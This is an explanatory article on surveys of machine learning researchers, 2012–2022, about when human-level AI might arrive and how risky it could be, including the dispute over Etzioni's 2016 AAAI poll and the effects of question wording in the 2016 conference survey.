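# Surveys of machine learning researchers on AI risk and timelines, 2016–2022

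## What the surveys measured and why they were run

In four surveys between 2016 and 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers gave their views on the future of their field. Depending on the survey, the questions covered when machines would match or overtake people at nearly all work, how likely the results were to be good or bad for humanity, and what researchers and governments should do in the meantime. Most respondents worked in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Both advocates of more work on AI risk and sceptics have cited the answers, because they bear on whether the people who build AI systems consider them dangerous.

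One way to learn what machine learning researchers think about AI risk and timelines is to ask everyone in a defined group the same questions and count the replies. Another is to collect statements by prominent researchers, but several writers who did this in 2014 and 2015 reached opposite conclusions depending on whom they quoted.

### The dispute over who spoke for the experts

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, could do enormous harm. He thought people should start work on the problem well before anyone could build one, though he did not claim that anyone was close. Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking also gave warnings around the same time. In early 2015 Bill Gates wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned", and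 the remark spread through reports such as Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*.

None of these people did AI research, and critics said so. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) drew on interviews with several people who did, including Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and concluded that AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence creeping up on them. In May 2015 the technologist Ramez Naam quoted four researchers, none of whom feared a machine uprising, in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). One of the four, Michael Littman of Brown University, had already dismissed human enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines as "purely science fiction", as Polhemus (2015) reported in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday"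 AI Fears In Live Science*.

Scott Alexander replied within days on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with a list of his own in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. It included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning; and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind. Viktoriya Krakovna shared the list with readers at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risks, in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015).

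Alexander accused the other side of cherry-picking, but his own list included only people who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term leap in machine intelligence. Neither list showed what share of the field held the same views as the people on it. Sorting people into worried and unworried also left out much of what they thought. LeCun was counted among the sceptics, yet Alexander quoted him as saying that even a very unlikely and very distant AI uprising called for thought and precautionary measures. Asking for a probability can capture a view like that, and Alexander himself turned to a survey that had done so.

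### The Müller and Bostrom survey, 2012–13

Vincent Müller, a philosopher then also at Oxford, ran the survey with Bostrom, who wanted the results for his book. The AI researcher Donald Michie had already polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) described this and other small polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and set out to ask more people in a form that later surveys could repeat.

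They wrote to four groups, about 550 people in all, and 170 replied:

- 43 of the 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly theorists and often critical of large claims for the field;
- 72 of the 111 participants in two Oxford conferences in 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the project of building machines with broad abilities like a person's;
- 26 of the roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence;
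- 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

Müller and Bostrom needed a term that respondents would not reject as vague or partisan, so they avoided "human-level" and "AGI" and coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). They defined it as a machine that can do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They later conceded that "most" could mean either most of the occupations that exist or the occupations that most working people have.

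Müller and Bostrom then asked by what year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Among the most-cited authors, the median for a 50% chance was 2050. The mean for a 50% chance across all respondents was much later than the median, at 2081. Respondents could enter any year up to 5000, and a few very distant dates can raise a mean considerably while hardly changing a median. Respondents could also tick "never", and 28 did so for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom excluded those replies, so 2075 is the median only of those who named a year.

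Respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of HLMI for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave the two bad outcomes 31%, which Müller and Bostrom summarised as about one in three. The most-cited authors gave the bad outcomes an average of 21%, with 13% on an outcome bad on balance and 8% on catastrophe, and gave the two good outcomes 60%. Participants in the AGI conferences put 24% on catastrophe alone.

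The headline figure therefore depended heavily on who responded. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who ran his own survey, objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts and that the largest group came from an AGI conference. The 21% figure is the better measure of what established researchers thought, although it is based on only 29 people.

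A mean of 8% for catastrophe is the average probability that respondents gave, not the share of them who expected one. Everyone could have answered 8%, or a few could have answered 50% and the rest close to zero. Dafoe and Russell report in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that more than half of the most-cited respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined chance of at least 15%, so the worry did not come only from a handful of pessimists.

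The views of the other 71 most-cited authors are harder to determine. People who find the subject silly may well ignore a questionnaire about it, and the replies would then misrepresent the group, an error statisticians call non-response bias. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers can settle very little. In their invitation letter, Müller and Bostrom had warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody replied.

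### Whom the later surveys reached

From 2016 on, survey organizers drew their samples from published lists, so people were no longer included because of an interest in AGI. One was the list of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society that elects fellows for significant and sustained contributions, usually over ten years or more. In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and one of the four researchers Naam had quoted, polled the fellows with a single question. AI Impacts, a research project on the timing and effects of advanced AI, gives the details in *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

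The other three surveys went to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (called NIPS until 2018 and NeurIPS since) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Specialists review the papers at both, so an author has at least contributed to work that passed review, but need not be senior. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that respondents to the first of the three surveys had a median career length of six years. They also acknowledged that these researchers represent machine learning and not the whole of AI, which includes robotics and other subjects.

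The second survey, in 2019, produced two papers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers attitudes to the control and use of the technology, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the predictions. Zhang and colleagues also recontacted everyone who had answered in 2016 to see whether they had changed their minds. AI Impacts ran the third survey in 2022 and contacted only a random subset of the authors, because another team was surveying the rest.

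| Survey | Date | Population | Invited | Responses | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni | March 2016 | AAAI fellows | 193 | 80 | Arrival of superintelligence |
| Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | Timing of HLMI and of narrower abilities; long-run effects; safety research |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019, with a corrected form in March 2020 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2018 | 2,652 | 524 | Ethics and governance; timing of human-level AI |
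| Zhang and colleagues, recontacted panel | 2019 | Respondents to the 2016 conference survey | 352 | 84 | Change in individual forecasts |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | about 4,271 | 738, some partial | Timing of HLMI; long-run effects; safety research |

Etzioni's poll got responses from 41% of the people invited, and the three conference surveys got responses from 21%, 20% and 17% in turn. A low response rate leaves more room for error if the people who did not respond hold different views from those who did, but it does not prove the results wrong, since the two groups may think alike.

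Not every respondent answered every question. Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of questions to keep the survey to about 12 minutes, and some questions reached only a few dozen people. Zhang and colleagues could use 296 of the 524 responses from 2019 for their forecasts. The sample size for each result is the number of people who answered that question, which is often well below the total in the table.

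### From individual answers to a group forecast

The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) varied between surveys. In 2016, Grace and colleagues adopted Müller and Bostrom's term but defined it much more demandingly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts used the same definition in 2022. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about a weaker "human-level" standard, met when machines can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Other things being equal, a harder target should take longer to reach, so a gap of a few years between two surveys' forecasts may reflect the definitions as much as any change of mind.

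Müller and Bostrom took the median of the years that people named, while the later teams fitted a smooth rising curve through three points from each respondent. In the conference surveys, these points might be a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Some respondents named years for fixed probabilities and others named probabilities for fixed years, and this difference in wording affected the answers. The height of the curve at any year is the probability the respondent gives to HLMI existing by then.

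To combine the curves, Grace and colleagues averaged their heights year by year. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability for year t, F₂(t) the second's, and so on up to n respondents, the group's curve is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The aggregate forecast averages the respondents' individual forecasts, and the date that newspapers quote is usually the year in which it reaches 50%. If one researcher gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the aggregate for 2040 is 45%, which neither believes. An aggregate can therefore look like a moderate consensus when respondents disagree sharply. The analysts also fitted gamma distributions, which eventually approach 100% and so cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come. Zhang and colleagues therefore advised care with the far end of their curves.

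### What researchers' beliefs are evidence of

A well-run survey shows what a group of researchers thinks, but not whether they will turn out to be right. Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" and not to obtain well-founded predictions. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, gave a similar caution in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, where he cited the most-cited authors' answers. He wrote that AI scientists know how to build practical systems but are not experts in long-range forecasting, and that their record at predicting progress in AI was mixed at best. He nonetheless wanted work on AI risk to begin early, and he and Bostrom both expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) later than the scientists did.

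There is still some reason to give the forecasts weight. Grace and colleagues acknowledged a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude extrapolation from past trends. But they also noted that fields such as computer hardware and solar energy have progressed fairly regularly over the long run, which an insider might project forward, and that it is well established that a pooled forecast tends to beat a random individual's. However, pooling only cancels errors that point in different directions, so it doesn't correct a mistake that the whole field shares.

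Researchers' beliefs also matter because they help shape how AI develops, even if the predicted dates are badly wrong. Researchers decide what to work on, and some have acted against uses of AI that they thought unethical. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives this reason for its 2019 survey. Katja Grace, who led the 2016 conference survey, also had a more practical motive. Grace (2017) wrote that people who worried about AI often thought its makers did not worry enough, but did not know why the makers disagreed, so her team asked them.

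## The 2016 poll of AAAI fellows and the dispute over it

Early in 2016 Bostrom gave a talk on superintelligence to an audience of mostly computer scientists at a major AI conference in Phoenix. Conitzer (2016) reports in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* that some AI researchers complained on social media that the platform gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. On a panel after the talk, Oren Etzioni got supportive laughs by pointing out that it contained no data, though he quickly added that this was inherent in the problem. Conitzer, himself an AI researcher, traced the hostility to the field's history. Early researchers had promised too much and then lost funding and standing, which taught their successors to avoid anything that looked like hype.

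In March, Etzioni collected some data of his own.

### One question for 193 fellows

AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, all senior researchers. The questionnaire, which AI Impacts reproduces, contained a single question. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Fellows apparently chose one of four answers. Eighty of them replied, a response rate of 41%, so the published percentages convert easily into people:

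| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* lists some of the field's best-known people among the respondents: the neural network pioneer Geoff Hinton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Ed Feigenbaum and Peter Norvig.

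Etzioni set a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom, who had asked about machines that could match a typical person in most professions. He asked about machines that would beat the best people at practically everything. His longest dated answer had no upper limit. Carmichael (2016), who interviewed Etzioni, reports in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* that many respondents would have chosen "several centuries from now" if they could. One fellow wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never" (BioEdge, *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*). How many of the 54 would have agreed is unknown.

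### From long timelines to no threat

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Bostrom's main data on the arrival of human-level AI came from opinion surveys, so a survey of better-placed experts could correct it.
2. AAAI fellows are such experts, and 74 of the 80 who replied put superintelligence more than 25 years away or said it would never come.
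3. Anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".
4. Therefore few experts believe that AI is a threat to humanity.

The conclusion follows only if nothing beyond the foreseeable horizon can be a threat, and Etzioni had not asked the fellows whether they believed this. The figure of 74 also combines 54 people who expected superintelligence with 20 who thought it would never exist. Those 20 had no reason to fear it, but someone who expected it in 2060, for example, might have feared it.

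Etzioni had a reason for thinking the risk low that did not depend on dates. In remarks that Marginal Revolution carried in 2015, he said that the dystopian picture of AI wrongly equates intelligence with autonomy. If he was right, even a superintelligence built next year would not necessarily turn on anyone. A poll about dates cannot test this claim. The argument over timing also predated the poll. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) listed timelines among the subjects of his reply to Etzioni.

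The headline later became milder. AI Impacts cited the article in 2019 as "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". The milder title still makes a claim about threat, which the fellows' answers do not cover.

### The reply by Dafoe and Russell

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine. Dafoe was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed, and FHI publicised the reply. Russell was one of the 80 fellows. His answer, "more than 25 years", placed him among the experts who supposedly saw no threat, although he had publicly warned of one.

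By the same reasoning, Bostrom would have been among them. Dafoe and Russell quoted his view that the median dates in the expert surveys put too little probability on late arrival. They also pointed out that his book's argument explicitly did not depend on a breakthrough being near. A poll showing that superintelligence is probably decades away therefore does not affect his case for early work.

Their most damaging objection was that Etzioni had asked the fellows only for a date, not about risk. Yet in his subtitle he had promised the views of "the people who should really know" on whether AI threatens humanity. When Müller and Bostrom asked about risk, over half of the most-cited authors who replied saw a substantial risk.

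Dafoe and Russell also argued that a catastrophe should not be ignored because it is distant, writing that by Etzioni's logic people should ignore climate change as well. Etzioni had complained that gloomy predictions leave out benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that an engineer who studies meltdowns has not forgotten that nuclear power stations make electricity, and that Bostrom himself expected enormous benefits if people could control the technology.

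They went too far in suggesting that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Sixty of the 80 fellows did give a dated answer, but someone asked when it will arrive may name the most likely period without being certain that it will. A fellow who thought superintelligence 60% likely, for example, would probably have picked a date.

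Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied. He maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data and that his article had provided "unique data" on the subject. He acknowledged that they still differed over the details and wrote that "time will tell". FHI called the response constructive, but in it Etzioni did not defend the 25-year horizon or explain how answers about dates could show what the fellows thought about danger.

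### What a single box leaves out

A fellow might give superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving within 10 years, a 25% chance in the following 15 years, a 50% chance later still, and a 20% chance of never arriving. The natural answer would be "in more than 25 years", the most likely of the four. But this fellow also sees a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years, which few people would call beyond the foreseeable horizon. The published result would be the same whether all 54 fellows who chose that answer held this view or all 54 put that chance below 1%.

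Researchers who give probabilities spread their forecasts widely. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences in early 2017. Their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061, which in Etzioni's poll would have meant "more than 25 years". Their median date for a 10% chance was 2035, only 18 years away. The fellows might have given lower chances because superintelligence is a harder target than HLMI, but the boxes they ticked don't show what chances they would have given.

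Walsh's results do support one of Etzioni's suspicions. Both men expected mainstream AI researchers to be more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, whose overall median for a 50% chance was 2040. The researchers Walsh surveyed gave dates about two decades later. Walsh got almost the same date as Müller and Bostrom, 2039, from readers of The Conversation, a news and opinion website, most of whom were presumably not AI experts. So Etzioni had good reason to ask a different group of researchers about dates.

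Dafoe and Russell nevertheless called his results "entirely consistent" with the surveys Bostrom cited. They were right about the dated answers. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom had given a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050, and only a 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years after that. Someone with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years", which in March 2016 meant after 2041. But someone who expected superintelligence in 2500 would have chosen the same answer, so the agreement is weak evidence that the two groups thought alike.

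The two surveys differ more in their "never" answers. A quarter of the fellows said never, compared with 7 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents (4%) when the question was about a 50% chance of HLMI, and 28 (16.5%) when it was about a 90% chance. Walsh noted that the results appear similar if Etzioni's question is equated with the one about a 90% chance, but he thought the question too ambiguous and the answers too coarse to support much comparison. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, a higher bar than HLMI, which may explain part of the gap, or the fellows may have been more sceptical.

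An older poll shows how much one more box can add. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom published the votes of the 123 people who answered:

| Answer in 2006 | People |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 |
| Between 11 and 25 years | 3 |
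| Between 26 and 50 years | 14 |
| More than 50 years | 50 |
| Never | 50 |

Under Etzioni's answer options, 64 of these respondents would have been counted as "more than 25 years". Of those, 14 chose the extra option, meaning they thought it might happen within 50 years, soon enough for the younger ones to see. The share who said 25 years or less was 7%, close to Etzioni's 7.5%, but 41% said "never", compared with 25% in his poll. The two polls asked different questions of different people, so that difference does not show that researchers' views had changed.

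Etzioni's poll does show that few of the senior researchers who replied expected superintelligence soon: none within 10 years and only six within 25. A quarter expected it never to come, though the poll doesn't reveal why. Some may have thought it impossible, while others may have thought that people would choose not to build it or would destroy themselves first. Some in the field did think it impossible. Russell later wrote of his surprise at hearing this view from AI researchers, in a passage that Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes. His example was a report from the AI100 organisation, which described superhuman robots as probably impossible.

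The other 113 fellows did not reply, so the 20 who said "never" are a quarter of the respondents but only a tenth of those invited.

### Whether a distant danger is a small one

The disagreement about timing and risk is easier to follow if the overall chance of disaster is split in two:

chance of disaster = chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence × chance of disaster if someone does.

A fellow who sees a 75% chance that superintelligence will ever arrive, and a 5% chance of disaster if it does, puts the overall chance of disaster at just under 4%, whether it arrives in 2050 or 2150. Another fellow might expect it by 2035 but be sure that it will do no harm, and so see no risk. Knowing when a fellow expects superintelligence therefore reveals little about how much risk they see, unless they expect it never to arrive.

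A long wait may still make disaster less likely if people use the time to learn how to control the technology. This is the best case for Etzioni's position, and close to what he told Carmichael. He said it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but saw nothing urgent or imminent in it. He had some evidence that machines were still weak. His institute had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science test, and no team scored above 60%. On this account, Etzioni and Russell disagreed less about whether superintelligence could be dangerous than about when to start working on the danger.

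There is a serious argument for waiting to work on AI risks. After Bostrom's talk in Phoenix, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi said it was as if everyone had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by immediately focusing on how to abuse it. Conitzer thought this an excellent point, since some present worries about AI will surely prove unfounded and early work on them may be wasted. But he added that there must also be risks nobody has noticed yet. He also questioned the comparison with climate change, because scientists can make reasonable predictions about global warming over a century, whereas most AI researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning, the neural-network method behind the field's recent successes.

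That unpredictability does not support Etzioni's argument, however, because if nobody can see further than 25 years ahead, nobody can be confident that what lies beyond is safe. Dafoe and Russell gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about his own subject, though a single mistake does not show that experts are usually too cautious.

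In 2020, Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", advances in AI that would warn of human-level machines. He argued that once one appeared, people would still have ample time to design reliable off-switches and decide what AI must not do. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objected that Bostrom and others had already asked what the warning signs would be, and that experts did not agree on the answer. A different reader noted in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the plan depends on how long the warning lasts. If human-level AI followed soon after the first canary, the work would have to begin before that canary appeared.

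## The 2016 conference survey: forecasts and the effect of wording

Two months after Oren Etzioni polled the AAAI fellows, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts began a much larger survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Etzioni had offered four answers to choose from, but Grace's team asked for probabilities. They also worded similar questions differently for different people to test whether the wording affected the answers, and found a large effect. The median answer was 40 years when researchers were asked when machines would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task, and 90 years when the question was about every occupation.

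### How the survey worked

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 NIPS and ICML authors, and 352 responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The respondents came from 43 countries, and 82% worked in academia. The team had developed the questions by interviewing machine learning researchers. They offered payment for taking part, and they left the subject out of the invitation email because people with strong views on it might otherwise have been more likely to reply.

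Most respondents answered a direct question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while a smaller group, chosen at random, answered a series about occupations that ended with full automation of labor. Questions about dates also came in two forms, and each respondent got one or the other:

- In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents said how many years would pass before an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened.
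- In the fixed-years framing, they said how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 50 years, except that the HLMI question used 40 years in place of 50.

Respondents received questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views on average. If one group's forecasts were much later than another's, the most likely cause was the difference in the questions.

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has the full wording (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI). The instructions were to ignore tasks at which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." A forecast of HLMI is therefore not a forecast of mass unemployment, since machines might be able to do every job for years before employers used them. People who got the HLMI question also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption",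 an assumption that the questions about occupations did not include.

### From three answers to one curve

In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answers put HLMI at 10% within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. To fill in the years between such points, Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. When k is 2, the chance of HLMI within t years is

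F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ).

With θ at 24.5 years, this curve gives 13% at 15 years, 49% at 40 and 91% at 100. These values are close to the median answers but don't match them exactly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't fit three points. The team chose each person's k and θ by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the person's answers.

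The aggregate forecast is the average of these curves, so it does not show how much the forecasters disagreed. If three forecasters give HLMI a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of existing by 2061, the group's 50% date is 2061, the same as if all three had said 50%.

Averaging also brings the early dates forward. The aggregate reached a 10% chance of HLMI after 9 years, but the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing put the 10% date 15 years away. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance of HLMI within 10 years was 1%. The minority who expected HLMI soon pulled the average up. If one person in ten were certain of HLMI within 9 years and the other nine thought it impossible in that time, the aggregate would also be 10%.

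Grace and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for their aggregate forecast by resampling the respondents 10,000 times. The interval measures how much the aggregate might have changed with a different sample of similar researchers, not the respondents' uncertainty about HLMI or their disagreement with one another. The interval was narrower when the team repeated the survey on a larger scale in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warned that this was due to the larger sample and not to any convergence of opinion.

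Grace (2017) reported in *Some survey results!* that more than half of respondents thought they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, even though respondents' forecasts varied widely.

### The headline forecasts

The aggregate forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor, counted from 2016, were:

| Event | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 9 years (2025) | 45 years (2061) |
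| Full automation of labor | 20 years (2036) | 122 years (2138) |

Some accounts of the survey give a third date, 2057, which is the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI in the fixed-probabilities framing. Grace preferred this date for comparisons with earlier surveys, which had used the same framing and whose medians for something like HLMI ran from 2035 to 2050. She was surprised that her respondents gave later dates after several years of rapid progress in machine learning. But her team had made the definition stricter, partly because they feared that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance.

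The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, and each respondent answered questions about four of them, chosen at random. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. For 20 of the 32 tasks, the aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of feasibility within ten years. It reached 50% at 5.6 years for folding laundry as well as a shop assistant, 8 years for translating about as well as an unskilled but fluent amateur, and 11.4 years for composing a US Top 40 song. The forecast was 33 years for writing a New York Times best-seller and 43 years for routinely proving publishable mathematical theorems.

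The team tried an indirect route to a forecast as well, using a method from the economist Robin Hanson. They asked how long each researcher had worked in an area, and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. Someone who had worked for 10 years and thought the area had come 20% of the way would need another 40 years at the same pace. In general,

years left = years worked × (1 − f) / f,

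where f is the fraction covered. Hanson had found that this gave much later dates than asking directly. The method assumes a steady pace, however, and 67% of Grace's respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, against 10% who said the first half. If that acceleration continued, a steady-pace projection would be too late. The published aggregate uses only the direct answers.

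### Why full automation cannot come after HLMI

HLMI covers every task, while full automation of labor requires only that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large, complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The reverse need not hold, because people also do things that belong to no occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and for any year t,

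chance of full automation by t ≥ chance of HLMI by t.

The forecasts had it the other way round, by 77 years at the 50% mark. The gap is not a product of the curve-fitting, since it also appears in the simple medians that AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives for each question:

| Event | Years until 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|
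| HLMI | 15 / 40 / 100 | 1% / 10% / 30% (within 40 years) |
| Truck driver | 5 / 10 / 20 | 50% / 75% / 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 / 13.5 / 20 | 30% / 60% / 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 / 30 / 50 | 5% / 20% / 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 / 50 / 100 | 0% / 1% / 10% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 / 90 / 200 | 0% / 0.01% / 3% |

At 20 years, the median chance was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. Grace correctly called this a factor of a thousand, but that ratio makes the difference sound more precise than it is. When many answers are at or near zero, small changes in a few of them can greatly alter the ratio. The gap of ten percentage points and the 50 years between the two medians for a 50% chance are steadier measures.

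Respondents gave a later date for automating even a single occupation than for HLMI. The median respondent expected it to take 50 years before machines had an even chance of replacing AI researchers, but 40 years before they could do every task, including AI research.

Different researchers forecast HLMI and full automation, so the gap is not evidence that any one person contradicted themselves. It does show that many researchers would have given a very different date if asked the other question. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it was not specific to the 2016 sample.

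### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they did not know the cause, but suggested several possibilities, which the medians help to test.

One difference is that only the HLMI question assumed science would continue without major disruption, so people forecasting full automation might have allowed for wars or other disasters. Disasters could explain some delay, but not one this large. The HLMI median implies at least a 10% chance of full automation within 20 years if nothing goes badly wrong. A researcher who accepted that figure would have to think a disruption at least 99.9% likely to bring the overall chance down to 0.01%.

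Respondents may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy. But the same group gave truck driving a 50% chance of automation within 10 years. That would be very fast for replacing the world's truck drivers, so at least for that job they were probably thinking about what machines could do.

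The forecasts fit poorly with another possible explanation for the wording effect, that "task" might suggest computer work while "occupation" suggests manual work. Respondents expected machines to take over truck driving and shop work long before AI research, which involves little manual skill. In the 2023 survey, researchers named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, ahead of science and healthcare.

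The order of the questions seems to explain the answers better. Before forecasting full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The median date for a 50% chance of automating that job was 100 years away, close to the 90 years they gave for all jobs. People asked about "every task" may never think of the hardest jobs to automate, but these respondents had just named one and had to allow for it in their next answer.

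Researchers may also have thought of a task as narrow and well defined, while a job includes choosing problems, dealing with colleagues and many other unwritten duties. Proving publishable theorems and working as an AI researcher sound about equally hard, but in the fixed-years framing the median chance within 50 years was 40% for the theorems and 10% for the job.

Grace warned readers about this effect of wording when she explained the paper's timeline, which shows narrow tasks and whole occupations side by side. The team had asked about mathematical research as a task but about AI researcher as an occupation. That difference in wording may account for most of the reason AI research appears harder to automate than mathematical research.

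Respondents may have read "task" narrowly, or thinking about particular jobs may have changed their forecasts. Both explanations may reflect the same tendency to forecast later dates when thinking about the hard parts. The survey cannot separate the two, since nobody answered both questions. If this tendency is the cause, the later dates may come from closer thought, or respondents may have focused too much on whichever job seemed hardest.

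### Asking for a year or asking for a chance

The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings are two ways to elicit the same forecast, so a person who puts the 50% date for HLMI 40 years away should also give a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years. However, respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance, while those in the fixed-years framing gave a median chance of 30% within 40 years.

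A mistake in the questionnaire made this direct comparison possible. The team had meant to ask about 50 years, as they did for the occupations and tasks, but typed 40, which happened to match the other group's median. They kept the 40-year figure in later surveys so the results would stay comparable.

The difference matters more when curves are fitted to the answers. The median fixed-years answers were 1% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 40. A gamma curve close to those points reaches 50% after about 60 years, about 20 years later than the other group's median. The 60-year figure is an extrapolation, because nobody in the fixed-years group gave an answer for dates more than 40 years away.

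The mismatch was larger still for the job of AI researcher. Respondents asked when the job would have a 50% chance of being automated said in 50 years, while those asked how likely this was within 50 years said 10%. The two groups agreed about truck drivers, both giving a 50% chance of automation within 10 years.

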